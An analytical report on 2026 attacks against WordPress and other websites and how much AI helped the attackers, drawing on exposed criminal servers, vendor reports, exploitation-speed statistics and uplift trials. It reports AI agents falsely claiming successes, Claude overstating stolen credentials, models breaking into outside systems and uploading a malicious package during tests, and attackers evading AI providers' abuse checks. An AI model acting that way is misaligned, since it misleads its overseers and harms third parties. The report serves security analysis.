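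The attackers' methods after breaking in were also familiar, and none required AI. They planted webshells and fake plugins, collected passwords and, in one case on watchTowr's decoys, tried to install a program to control the server remotely.

Among defenders, Wordfence attributes the speed of its response to its AI-assisted system for analysing flaws, which it had built partly to handle the large number of reports to its bounty programme. Its response included a firewall rule for paying customers on the day of the release. Advance coordination between WordPress and hosting companies also helped, and Automattic said that the sites it hosts were protected before the fix came out. Drupal did not force updates for its 2014 release.

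WordPress owners have had to patch urgently twice more since July. *Critical WordPress Vulnerability Exploited Immediately After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in September attackers began using another critical flaw within hours of its disclosure. *Fresh WordPress Vulnerability in Attackers' Crosshairs* (Arghire, 2026) reports that at the end of October they were attempting to exploit a third, which also needed no login. AI-assisted searching is a plausible reason for these repeated discoveries, given the flood of reports to the WordPress security team since July. Owners have about as little time to install each fix before attacks begin as they did in 2014, give or take a few hours, but they now have to do so every month or two.

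## What attackers' servers and accounts reveal about their use of AI

A victim's server log shows what an attacker sent, but seldom whether a person or a model wrote it. To find out, investigators have to examine the attacker's own servers or accounts. In 2026 they could often examine the servers, because several criminals left their working folders open to anyone on the internet. AI companies can also look through the accounts of customers they suspect.

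The best evidence that an attacker used AI is a session log, which records what a person told an agent to do and what the agent did. An AI company's account records contain similar detail, but outsiders can't verify them. Code style is weaker evidence, because a model might have written a whole script or only tidied it and added comments. Speed is weaker still, since ordinary scripts are fast too.

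### WP-SHELLSTORM, a mass attack with known flaws

The criminals behind an operation that researchers call WP-SHELLSTORM broke into websites in bulk, left a webshell on each and packaged the access for resale. In June 2026 one of them started a simple web server to move some files and left it running for 22 days without a password. *How WP-SHELLSTORM Exposed 1.4M WordPress Sites* (2026), by SOCRadar, a company that tracks criminal groups, describes about 800 megabytes of attack scripts, target lists, logs and typed commands.

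The scripts targeted 27 flaws, all already public. According to the logs, three of the scripts performed very differently from one another. The exact counts come from Bassill, who writes a personal security blog, and agree with SOCRadar's rounded counts.

| Software with the flaw | Sites tried | Webshells placed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeze, a WordPress plugin that speeds up sites | 45,057 | 17,064 | 38% |
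| ThemeREX Addons, a WordPress plugin | 46,648 | 3,378 | 7% |
| JCE, a text editor for Joomla | more than 560,000 | 77 | about 0.01% |

These figures are rare measurements from live sites of p, the share of attempts that succeed in the break-even model. The group needed fewer than three attempts for each Breeze webshell and about 7,300 for each Joomla one. SOCRadar attributes such gaps to differences in how many owners had patched. The quality of the target lists probably mattered too. The group used a search engine for internet-connected systems to look for sites with a particular plugin, but its largest file was a list of 587,034 Joomla targets, many of which may never have had the editor installed.

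The 38% for Breeze is surprisingly high, because the flaw works only if the site owner has switched on an option that is off by default (The Hacker News, 2026), so most sites with the plugin were never exposed. The group may have narrowed its list to sites with the option on, or its software may have recorded some failures as successes. The 17,000 is the group's own count.

Three other totals from this case are easy to confuse. The 1.4 million in SOCRadar's title is the number of domains on the group's target lists. The title calls them "exposed", which overstates what being on a target list shows. Because the lists included the Joomla targets, at most about 800,000 of the domains can have been WordPress sites. Ctrl-Alt-Intel, a second research team that studied the same folder, removed duplicates and found evidence of a break-in at 25,195 sites, or 1.8% of the domains listed. SOCRadar counted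 a little over 5,700 webshells that were still active.

A site drops out of the last count when its owner or hosting company deletes the webshell, but it stays in the second because the break-in still happened. The two teams published more than two weeks apart and used different methods, so the difference between the counts doesn't measure how quickly owners cleaned up. Someone buying access from the group would care about the 5,700, but the 25,195 matters more to owners because an intruder may have copied passwords before anyone removed the webshell.

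The number of attempts is less certain. Bassill credits Ctrl-Alt-Intel with a count of more than 850,000 attempts on about 442,000 different combinations of flaw and site. But the Joomla flaw alone was tried on 560,000 sites, which would make at least 560,000 combinations. The 442,000 figure may leave out some of the group's runs.

Neither SOCRadar nor The Hacker News mentions any use of AI by the group. Bassill writes that an AI assistant plainly wrote some of the comments in the scripts, but he gives no examples. Even if he is right, AI only helped the group program a scanner, which criminals could already do without it. The group also had little need for a model that builds exploits, because other people had already published the exploits it used. F, the fixed cost, was therefore close to zero.

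A month earlier, the same group had stolen 613 configuration files from systems at nine companies, including passwords for cloud services and production databases. SOCRadar thinks this theft paid for the attack on websites. The group moved from larger victims to smaller ones, whereas some forecasts predict that attackers will do the reverse as their tools improve.

### A government warning based on speed

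On 9 July 2026, the day SOCRadar published its findings, the Australian Cyber Security Centre issued *Large-scale exploitation campaign targeting website content management systems (CMS)*, a warning it rated critical. The warning describes a worldwide campaign whose victims included many small and medium-sized Australian businesses.

Australia's cyber agency said the rapid scanning and exploitation in a global campaign against content management systems could indicate the use of AI tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Australian Cyber Agency Warns of Global CMS Exploitation Campaign*. *Warning*, from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, then reported this as an Australian assessment that AI may be speeding up the campaign.

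The campaign looks a lot like WP-SHELLSTORM. Hollingworth, a reporter at Cyber Daily, reproduces 16 entries from the alert's list of flaws. Eight of them are among the ten that SOCRadar identifies as WP-SHELLSTORM's main targets. SOCRadar's *WP-SHELLSTORM*, a summary page on the operation, also names Craft CMS, MetInfo and MaxSite, three more products from the Australian list.

Nobody appears to have confirmed that the two are the same campaign, and several groups could have used the same public exploits. If they are the same, fairly ordinary scripts produced the speed that made the agency suspect AI.

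### An operator with a team of agents

Panwar, a consultant at the security company CloudSEK, describes a case with much better evidence. A Chinese-speaking criminal had left his working folder open. It contained more than 142,000 files, most of them apparently from July 2026. The files included transcripts of his sessions with several AI agents.

The transcripts show that the man chose the targets, sent tasks to the agents through a messaging app and misled them about the purpose of the work. The agents mapped each target's systems, looked for flaws and searched for passwords and keys. He wanted them to work unattended and repeatedly complained when they stopped to ask for confirmation.

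Most of the named targets were cryptocurrency businesses. Panwar counted about 34 confirmed breaches. This count ignores the operator's claims of success and includes only cases where the files contained real stolen data or working credentials. The operator also held keys and recovery phrases for hundreds of people's cryptocurrency wallets, but he had copied most of these from a database that another criminal had left unprotected.

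At the same time, he was attacking WordPress sites in bulk. His files list 12,048 administrator accounts he had created on 8,996 sites. CloudSEK's summary gives a figure of more than 12,000 confirmed backdoors, but the number of sites better indicates how many owners he harmed. The investigators worked only from a copy of the folder and contacted no victims, so both figures depend on the attacker's records.

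Panwar calls the method wp2shell, and the campaign grew between 16 and 20 July, around the release of the WordPress fix. If all of the sites were taken over through that flaw, one man used it to compromise nearly 9,000, while ELLIO's honeypots recorded takeover attempts from only three addresses. That would be consistent with a total of thousands of victims, and would also show how much honeypots can miss.

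It is unclear how much the agents did in this part of the operation. Panwar presents the whole operation as the work of an AI fleet, but the transcripts described in detail concern individual targets. For the WordPress sites, the evidence is an automated process and the list of accounts it produced. An agent may have written the program, started it, or both. Once the program worked, it could have created an account on each site without a model making any decisions.

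Other parts of the operation failed. The operator checked 6,326 targets for a flaw in a different kind of software but didn't break into any of them.

### Other cases with agents

In October, The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) reported on another exposed server that SOCRadar had found. It belonged to a Russian-speaking criminal who breaks into systems and sells the access. The server held AI session logs and the settings for 51 specialised agents. He used the agents to scan for targets, break in and explore what he found. His targets included sites with the July WordPress flaw.

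In one automated run, the system scanned 4,708 targets, confirmed access to the administration panels of 429 WordPress sites and placed 32 webshells in 61 seconds. The session logs are good evidence that the attacker used AI. The speed adds little to that evidence, because a script without AI can easily place a file every two seconds.

AI may have contributed less to the headline figure of 628,000 records than it seems. The attacker ran two campaigns, an automated one against websites around the world and a manual one against Ukrainian energy and other critical infrastructure. All the records came from four Ukrainian organisations, so a person may have done much of the work of obtaining them.

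In at least one operation, scripts clearly broke into the machines while agents organised the work. Hackread's *45,000 Attacks, 5,300+ Backdoors Tied to China-Linked Cybercrime Operation* describes a group whose agent-based system took each job through planning, review, scanning and a final report. Four custom scripts exploited known flaws. By the group's own records, it made about 45,000 attempts and put backdoors on 5,374 machines. It preferred financial and cryptocurrency companies to businesses like the bakery.

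Agents also waste effort. Hunt.io's *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes an operation in Asia in which one agent reported early on that an attack had worked. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, yet the system kept assigning work based on that report. An attacker with cheap tokens can tolerate the wasted effort. But such false reports are a good reason not to rely on agents' reports to count victims, and CloudSEK was right to look for the stolen data instead.

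Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, found a Chinese-speaking group using AI agents on valuable web servers it had already broken into in Brazil, Canada, Vietnam and elsewhere. Agents that could cheaply search thousands of small sites for anything worth selling would make each hacked site more valuable to attackers, but none of these cases shows anyone doing that profitably.

### A course in breaking into WordPress

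SOCRadar's *WP Botnet Master* (2026) reports that on 13 July the company's researchers recovered the files of a man who had collected 2,118,764 administrator logins for 606,591 domains. They traced him to a paid course that teaches people to attack WordPress with the help of AI. The report makes the strongest claim about novices, saying that the course lets students run such operations "with almost no skill of their own".

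He got most of the logins by guessing passwords, which requires neither a new flaw nor a language model. On 10,548 sites, the username and password were both "admin". The 606,591 domains would be about 1% of the WordPress sites Censys counted, which is believable. An average of 3.5 administrator logins per domain seems high for small sites, so the list may contain repeats or logins that never worked. SOCRadar found only 137 active webshells.

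Most of the evidence of AI use concerns the course. Its posts name Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as tools for writing and checking exploits. A Turkish customer of the course, not the student with the 2.1 million logins, wrote in a chat that the system did everything while he drank soda. SOCRadar also describes one exploit in the toolkit, dated the day the flaw it targets became public, as AI-assisted. The student with the logins had taken that exploit from a public code-sharing site.

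He seems to have done much of the work himself. His files include 19 small scripts for fixing, patching and testing the main programs, which SOCRadar sees as a sign of hands-on development. His public profile describes him as a web developer and software engineer. He was hardly a beginner, though he may well have used AI to write the code, as most programmers now do.

SOCRadar estimates that if all 295 members of the course's community copied him, they would collect 600 million logins or more. At 606,591 domains each, they would need 179 million domains, about three times the number of WordPress entities in the Censys count. In practice, the students would keep guessing the same weak passwords on the same sites. SOCRadar labels the figures as projections, and it could confirm only about three paying students.

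The table compares the four operations that attacked WordPress sites in bulk.

| Operation | Sites listed or scanned | Sites entered, by the attackers' records | Share | Best evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WP-SHELLSTORM | 1.4 million | 25,195 | 1.8% | A blogger's remark about code comments |
| CloudSEK's case | 3.4 million | 8,996 | 0.3% | Session transcripts, mainly about other targets |
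| CyberXero, one run | 4,708 | 429 | 9% | Session logs and agent settings |
| WP Botnet Master | 272 million | 606,591, mostly through guessed passwords | 0.2% | Course posts and another student's chat |

The evidence of AI use is weakest for the two largest operations. WP-SHELLSTORM broke into nearly three times as many sites as CloudSEK's operator, and the records of both cover about three weeks. A campaign's size is therefore not a reliable sign of AI use. The comparison isn't a fair test of AI, though, because the two used different flaws and CloudSEK's operator was attacking dozens of cryptocurrency businesses at the same time, which he might not have managed without AI. The shares of listed sites that attackers broke into are also hard to compare, because a list can be anything from a carefully chosen set of targets to every address the attacker could find.

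### A zero-day in a model's style

As far as the records show, these four operations exploited only publicly known flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes a more worrying case, in which several criminal groups were planning a mass attack together. One of their scripts exploited a zero-day in a popular, free web-based tool for managing servers. Google believes that AI helped to find the flaw and write the exploit. This was the first time it had identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it thought AI had developed.

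Google had no session logs in this case, so it relied on the script, which contained long, textbook-style explanations and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. These features gave Google "high confidence" that the criminals had used a model, though it didn't think they had used its own model, Gemini.

The features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, since criminals rarely include tutorials in their exploits. They are weaker evidence about who found the flaw, because a person could have discovered it and then asked a model to write the script. Google adds that the flaw was a mistake in the tool's logic, of a kind that language models are good at noticing and conventional scanners are not. AI could therefore plausibly have found it, but skilled people find such mistakes too.

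The flaw let an attacker skip the second step of a login, such as a code sent to a phone. The attacker would still have needed a valid username and password, so the flaw was much less suited to attacking strangers' sites than the WordPress flaw of July. Google reported the login flaw to the tool's developers and says this may have prevented the attack. It doesn't report any victims.

Code style will probably become less useful as evidence. Criminals can delete telltale comments, and as more programmers use AI for routine work, a script in a model's style will reveal little about its author.

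### The AI companies' own records

An AI company can read the requests attackers send to its own models, so it doesn't have to guess from style how they used AI. Google found that attackers most often use language models as other people do, for research and for solving technical problems. It also saw a more ambitious use by APT45, a North Korean group, which sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google thinks the group could not practically have managed such a large collection of exploits without AI.

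That is close to a claim of uplift, but it is Google's judgement, and Google doesn't say how many of the exploits worked or whom the group attacked with them. If criminals did the same with plugin flaws, they could prepare exploits for many rarely used plugins at once.

The best-known reports from Anthropic and OpenAI are a year or more old. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude sometimes overstated its results, for example by reporting passwords that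 didn't work.

The 80 to 90% figure is a share of the labour and doesn't measure uplift. The targets were also large organisations, each worth a separate effort.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods to work faster, without gaining new abilities from OpenAI's models. That conclusion was reasonable at the time, but it shouldn't be applied to current models, because an OpenAI model found the July WordPress flaw nine months later.

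### Break-ins during safety tests

Some of the clearest evidence that AI models can break into real systems comes from accidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar incidents with their own models. Nobody had prepared these systems as targets, so the incidents partly weaken the objection that agents succeed only in laboratories. We can't calculate a success rate from them, though, and they were not crimes. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, but criminals can't freely use that model.

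### Which attackers investigators see

Apart from Google's zero-day, investigators learned of nearly all the 2026 criminal operations described here because someone had left a folder publicly accessible. Careful groups are therefore missing from this sample. They may also be the most skilled at using AI, in which case the evidence from exposed servers understates the threat.

The bias could also run the other way, because agents can expose attackers' files. CybersecAsia reports that one attacker's agent started a web server in his working folder, which published his target lists, session logs and access keys. If agents often make this mistake, investigators will find a larger share of the operations that use AI than of those that don't.

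Missing evidence is also hard to interpret. A criminal who asks a chatbot for help on his laptop leaves no transcript on the server he attacks from. WP-SHELLSTORM's operators could have done this for months without leaving a trace in the exposed folder, so the folder can show at most that the attack didn't depend on agents running there. SOCRadar and CloudSEK also sell threat-detection services, and an attack by an AI fleet gets more attention than one by a few old scripts. That is a reason to give more weight to the counts in their reports than to the adjectives.

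Each AI company can read only its own records. Google concluded that the criminals with the zero-day had probably not used Gemini, but it couldn't look up which model they had used. When people download a model and run it themselves, no company has records of what they do with it.

The operator CloudSEK described ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but Panwar found that he sent their requests through his own server to a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied only the agent software, so neither would have seen the work in its account records. For the same reason, finding Claude Code on a criminal's server doesn't prove that the attack used a Claude model.

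Panwar thinks the attacker did this partly to save money and partly to avoid the large companies' abuse checks. If other criminals do the same, a company that improves its checks could see less misuse in its own records while the total number of attacks doesn't change.

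## Statistics on exploitation speed and attack volume

Security companies publish statistics on how quickly attackers in general exploit new flaws and how often they attack, which can't be learned from the exposed folders of a few criminals. In 2026, several companies said the time owners have to install a fix had fallen from weeks or months to days or hours, and some blamed AI. Their figures are hard to compare because the companies timed different things.

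### What each company timed

The lowest figure is an estimated mean time to exploit of minus seven days in 2025. It comes from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the yearly report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The count starts when the software's maker releases a fix, so a negative time means that attackers were already using the flaw as a zero-day. Kutscher takes the figure to mean that exploitation "is routinely occurring before a patch is even released".

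The average time from fix to exploitation can be negative even if attackers exploited most flaws only after the fix, because a few flaws that spies used for months before anyone noticed can pull it below zero. Kutscher gives the figure in a passage about espionage groups that break into routers and similar network equipment, and doesn't say how many flaws it covers. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), its statistics come from investigations of targeted attacks. The untargeted attacks that reach a bakery's website are quite different.

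The 22 seconds in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* is the median time between one group breaking in and a second group receiving access, and is unrelated to patching.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) reports figures from the security company Rapid7 on the time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US agency CISA's list of exploited flaws. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5.

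CISA has to learn of an attack and confirm it before listing the flaw, so Rapid7's figure would fall if CISA worked faster, even if attackers did not. For the WordPress flaw of July 2026, Rapid7's method would give four days, although Patchstack saw the first attempts after about 90 minutes.

Patchstack's own figure is the most relevant to small sites because it is the only one specifically about WordPress. For heavily exploited flaws published in 2025, Patchstack found a median of five hours between the release of its firewall rule, which normally coincides with the flaw's disclosure, and the first exploitation attempt it saw. It calls this the time to "mass exploitation", but the first attempt may come from a single attacker, long before any mass attack.

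The five-hour figure is also a weighted median, which gives more weight to flaws that attackers tried more often. The unweighted median was roughly a day, since attackers had tried about half of the high-impact flaws within 24 hours. Both figures describe the flaws that attackers targeted most, which drew about 95% of the attempts on that year's flaws, so they don't show how soon, or whether, attackers will try a typical new plugin flaw.

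No usable number supports the other two claims. Sivesind (2026), in *Why Time Is Your Biggest Vulnerability in the AI Era*, describes a report by Synack, a company that tests its clients' security, and says that the window has shrunk to "a matter of hours". Sivesind measures the window from a flaw's discovery in one passage and from its disclosure in another. Synack's sample consists of more than 11,000 flaws that its researchers apparently found in clients' systems. Such a sample can show which mistakes are common, but not when criminals first exploited them.

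Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) makes the boldest claim, that AI has cut the window "from months to mere hours", but doesn't explain how Verizon arrived at this.

| Company | Start | End | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Kutscher) | Release of the fix | First exploitation | Exploited flaws, number not stated | Mean of −7 days |
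| Rapid7 | Publication of the flaw | Listing by CISA | Flaws on CISA's list | Median of 5 days, mean of 28.5 days |
| Patchstack | Release of its firewall rule | First attempt it saw | The most-attacked WordPress flaws of 2025 | Weighted median of 5 hours |
| Synack | Discovery or disclosure | Exploitation | More than 11,000 flaws | "A matter of hours" |
| Verizon (press release) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "Mere hours" |

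### How the same attacks can give −16 days or 21 days

These methods can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose that attackers first exploit five flaws 2 hours, 4 hours, 6 hours, 10 days and 95 days after each fix comes out, and that they exploit a sixth as a zero-day for 200 days before its fix.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean, leaving out the zero-day | 21 days |
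| Median, leaving out the zero-day | 6 hours |
| Mean of all six | −16 days |
| Median of all six | 5 hours |
| Median of all six, weighted by attempts, if the 2-hour flaw drew 60% of them | 2 hours |
| Median without the zero-day, if an agency lists each flaw four days after the first attack | 4 days and 6 hours |

The same attackers work at the same speed in every row, but adding one zero-day moves the mean by more than five weeks and the median by an hour. A company that began to investigate more espionage cases could therefore report a large fall in its mean even if nothing had changed for the owners of small sites.

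Estimates for past years disagree even more. Google's mean for 2018 was 63 days, according to Help Net Security, while the newsletter Resilient Cyber cites a Zero Day Clock median of 771 days for the same year. A few very slow cases usually pull the mean above the median, so a median 12 times as large as the mean almost certainly comes from different flaws or a different definition. Comparing an older figure from one source with a newer figure from the other could produce almost any rate of decline.

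Exploitation of recent flaws can also look faster than it is because the slower attacks haven't happened yet. Patchstack's data on flaws from 2025 end in February 2026, so they can't include delays longer than about 14 months. If attackers first exploit one of those flaws in 2027, including it would raise the average delay for 2025.

Rapid7's figures are less affected by some of these problems because the mean and median it reports both fell by a large fraction. Attackers probably got faster in 2025, at least against the kinds of software on CISA's list. The number of newly published high-severity flaws with confirmed exploitation also rose, from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. That count depends on how many flaws researchers published and how closely defenders watched, as well as on what attackers did.

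### Breaches that begin with a software flaw

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Among breaches not caused by mistakes or by insiders misusing their access, 31% began with attackers exploiting a flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. Exploited flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years.

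Some of that change comes from how Verizon collected and sorted the cases. It added new contributors and gathered far more data in bulk from ransomware groups and large extortion campaigns. A single flaw in widely used business software can produce hundreds of victims in such a campaign. Verizon also began to count pretexting, in which an attacker talks a victim into helping, as a separate way in. This moved some cases out of the stolen-password category, which fell from 22% to 13%. Under the old categories, stolen passwords would have been at 16%, and exploited flaws would still have ranked first.

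Other companies rank the ways attackers get in differently. In Mandiant's investigations, exploits have been the most common way for six years in a row, accounting for 32% in 2025. Rapid7 attributes 25% to exploits and 44% to logins with valid accounts that lacked multi-factor authentication. All three companies were describing roughly the same year, so much of the disagreement must come from whose break-ins they investigate.

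Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) counts 7,152 breaches at small and medium-sized businesses, 26% of which began with an exploited flaw. Verizon defines a breach as a confirmed disclosure of data to someone unauthorised, so the count excludes attacks that only fill a small business's site with spam or redirect its visitors to a fraudulent shop. Verizon also reports that ransomware hits small organisations disproportionately, so the 7,152 cases probably include many more locked office networks than hijacked websites.

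The most relevant category is "basic web application attacks", which had 2,281 breaches, about a tenth of the total. Attackers in this category most often used stolen passwords. The category's share of all breaches has been falling. Verizon suggests that defenders may have made simple attacks harder, or that attackers now do more after they get in, which moves the case into another category.

Verizon's best-documented figures on speed are about repairs. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list that scanners found in their systems, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organisation had 16 of these flaws to fix, up from 11, and Verizon thinks the extra work explains much of the delay.

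In a separate set of more than a billion scan records, 60% to 70% of flawed copies were still unrepaired a week after detection in every year from 2022 to 2025. An attacker who waits a week can therefore still reach at least 60% of the original targets, and attacking within hours would add at most about two-thirds more targets. The gain may be larger for WordPress sites with automatic updates, because many install a fix within a day or two.

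Most persistent attacks target older flaws, so they don't depend on speed. Verizon looked at 991 flaws on CISA's list that attackers had used in the previous 12 months. Nearly half were attacked almost constantly, on an average of 96% of days. Only 20% of those dated from 2024 or 2025, so organisations had had about two years or more to fix the rest. If a flaw goes unused for a month, the chance that attackers return to it within the next 30 days falls by about half, and it keeps falling for about a year.

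### More flaws, but about as many attacks

If attackers were turning new flaws into exploits much faster, one might expect them to attack more. Wordfence publishes a quarterly count for WordPress.

| Measure | January to March 2026 | Change from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| New flaws | 2,738 | +23.7% |
| "Common and dangerous" new flaws | 198 | +98.0% |
| Requests that matched a firewall rule | 9.1 billion | −0.3% |
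| Requests blocked because of the sender's address | 3.4 billion | +42.5% |
| Addresses sending hostile requests | 16.9 million | +35.3% |
| Password guesses blocked | 16.0 billion | +15.3% |
| Sites with malware | 474,000 | +1.4% |

The 0.3% fall leaves out requests that Wordfence blocked because it already knew the sender's address, so it doesn't show that attackers ignored the many additional flaws researchers found. If the two counts don't overlap, the total rose by about 9%. That rise may not reflect more attacks, because only paying customers get the address blocking and their number may have risen.

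Surprisingly few of the 9.1 billion requests targeted specific flaws. The ten most targeted flaws drew about 50 million requests, or half of one percent. Much of the rest is presumably probing and generic attacks. Nine neighbouring internet addresses, with almost identical counts, sent 630 million requests, so one operator could probably change the quarterly total by 7% by starting or stopping. Another 15% of the requests carried the same misspelt browser name, which suggests they came from copies of a single old script rather than from AI agents devising each attack.

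An important new attack could easily go unnoticed in a total like this. Wordfence blocked 11 million attempts to exploit the July WordPress flaw. Ten times that number would equal about one ordinary day's traffic and add only about 1% to a quarterly count.

The number of "common and dangerous" flaws nearly doubled in a single quarter, from about 100 to 198. Wordfence itself handled the disclosure of 44% of them, so part of the rise may reflect the surge in reports to its bounty programme. Attackers also take time to start exploiting a flaw, if they ever do, so one published in March could hardly have contributed much to attacks between January and March.

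The number of infected sites matters most to owners, but the reported 1.4% rise is uncertain because Wordfence gives it as 100% elsewhere in the same report. Wordfence also gives exactly 100% for two other malware counts, which looks like the output of a program that had no earlier figure for comparison, so 1.4% is more likely to be right. All these figures predate the July flaw and the strongest models of 2026, so they can't show what happened to infections afterwards.

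### Two plugin flaws a year after their fixes

Attackers have kept exploiting flaws in the plugins GutenKit and Hunk Companion long after updates that fix them became available. Researchers reported the flaws to Wordfence in September and October 2024. GutenKit had more than 40,000 active installations and Hunk Companion had 8,000. Neither plugin checked who was asking it to install another plugin, so a stranger could add malicious code to a site.

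Wordfence's *Mass Exploit Campaign Targeting Arbitrary Plugin Installation Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a wave of mass attacks that began on 8 October 2025, after several earlier waves. By the time of the article, Wordfence had blocked more than 8,755,000 attempts since releasing its first firewall rules in autumn 2024, so the total covers more than the October wave.

The two plugins together had about 48,000 installations, so Wordfence alone blocked about 180 attempts per installation. Attackers must have sent most of these requests to sites that had neither plugin, or to the same sites repeatedly, which makes sense when an attempt costs almost nothing. The volume also shows that a plugin on 8,000 sites can be worth attacking on a large scale once a working exploit exists and the fixed cost has fallen close to zero, as the break-even model predicts.

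The attacks continued into the first quarter of 2026, when the Hunk Companion flaw was still among Wordfence's ten most-attacked, with 2.6 million blocked requests. Nothing in Wordfence's account of the campaign suggests that attackers needed AI. An owner who had updated either plugin at any time in the previous ten months would have been safe from the October wave, however quickly the first attackers had moved in 2024.

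### Whether AI caused the speed-up

None of these statistics records whether an attacker used AI. When Rapid7 and Verizon attribute faster exploitation to AI, they are interpreting a trend that has other possible causes. Researchers publish exploit code sooner and more often, and spies use more zero-days. Companies with more sensors also see the first attempt earlier, which makes attackers look faster even when they aren't.

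The timing is a bigger problem for the claim that AI caused the decline. Help Net Security reports that Google's mean time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one in 2024. It then fell to minus seven in 2025. So 64 days of the 70-day decline had happened by 2024, when AI agents had only just begun to exploit known flaws in laboratory tests. The Zero Day Clock's median had also fallen to about four hours by 2024. AI may have continued the decline, but it can't have caused most of it.

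Mandiant's investigators, who were better placed than most to notice AI use, found criminals using it to save time on reconnaissance, deception and malware. But Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". It attributed the great majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures.

For a more direct comparison, Verizon used data from Anthropic on 793 users whom Anthropic had acted against for malicious hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the ways into a system that these users sought help with, 44% were kinds of phishing and 32% involved exploiting flaws. But phishing stayed at 16% of breaches while exploitation rose by half. If AI help were driving the breach figures, phishing should have grown at least as much as exploitation.

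That is suggestive, though AI could help more with exploits than with phishing emails, which criminals could already write well enough. The data also come from one company's customers and show what they asked about, but not whether it worked. Anthropic rated 99% of them as medium or low risk. Most of the techniques they asked about were old, and the median technique could already be carried out by 55 known malicious programs or hacking tools.

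The evidence against a large effect of AI is old for this subject. Verizon's breach data ends in October 2025, Mandiant's investigations end in December 2025, and Wordfence's quarterly data ends in March 2026. By late 2026, AI agents were far more capable. Resilient Cyber describes a project called MOAK, in which an automated system exploited 174 of 178 flaws from CISA's list in an average of 21 minutes each. Those flaws were already public, and exploits for many of them probably were as well, but the result makes it plausible that AI will shorten the time to exploit even if it had done little by 2025.

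If AI is speeding attackers up, the time to exploit should fall most for complicated flaws and for rarely used plugins, where writing an exploit used to be slow or unprofitable. It should hardly change for simple flaws in popular plugins, which attackers were already exploiting within hours. Patchstack already records the first attempt on each flaw, so it could test this by sorting flaws by difficulty and number of installations and publishing the time to exploit for each group every year.

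## Human trials and expert judgements of the uplift

Company statistics can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in the same years. Researchers can isolate that effect by giving AI to some people, withholding it from others and setting both groups the same hacking tasks. Such experiments are rare, and only one large randomised trial seems to exist. It used models from 2025.

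### A trial with 157 people

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the trial from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with some background in security (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Between September 2025 and January 2026, they attempted challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half could use leading chatbots of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. RAND's summary doesn't mention web applications, so the tasks may have had little in common with an attack on a WordPress plugin.

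The researchers set three attack chains, each a sequence of steps that a participant had to complete from start to finish. On the easiest chain, novices with AI had a completion rate 18 percentage points higher than novices without it. The gain was 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly account for them.

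AI may still have made a difference. Suppose that 80 novices took part, half of them with AI, and that about 30% finished the easiest chain (both figures are invented). The margin of error on the gap between the groups would be about 20 points either way, so an observed gain of 18 points would fit a true effect anywhere from slightly negative to nearly 40 points. The harder chains couldn't show much about AI's effect, because when everyone fails a task, the results don't show who was closer to succeeding. Technical participants may also have gained less on the easiest chain because many of them would have finished it without AI.

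Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough basic knowledge or motivation to get started. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though these differences weren't significant either. The speed figures exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower people finish, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed, and the true time saving for any one person would be larger.

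The model refused at least one request from half the participants who had AI, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up requests. Safeguards therefore seriously slowed about one in five of the AI users.

### The same tasks, a few months later

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The human participants had been given eight hours. The agent solved every challenge, including those that nearly all the human participants had failed to solve, in under an hour each and for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions and intervened only when programs stopped responding.

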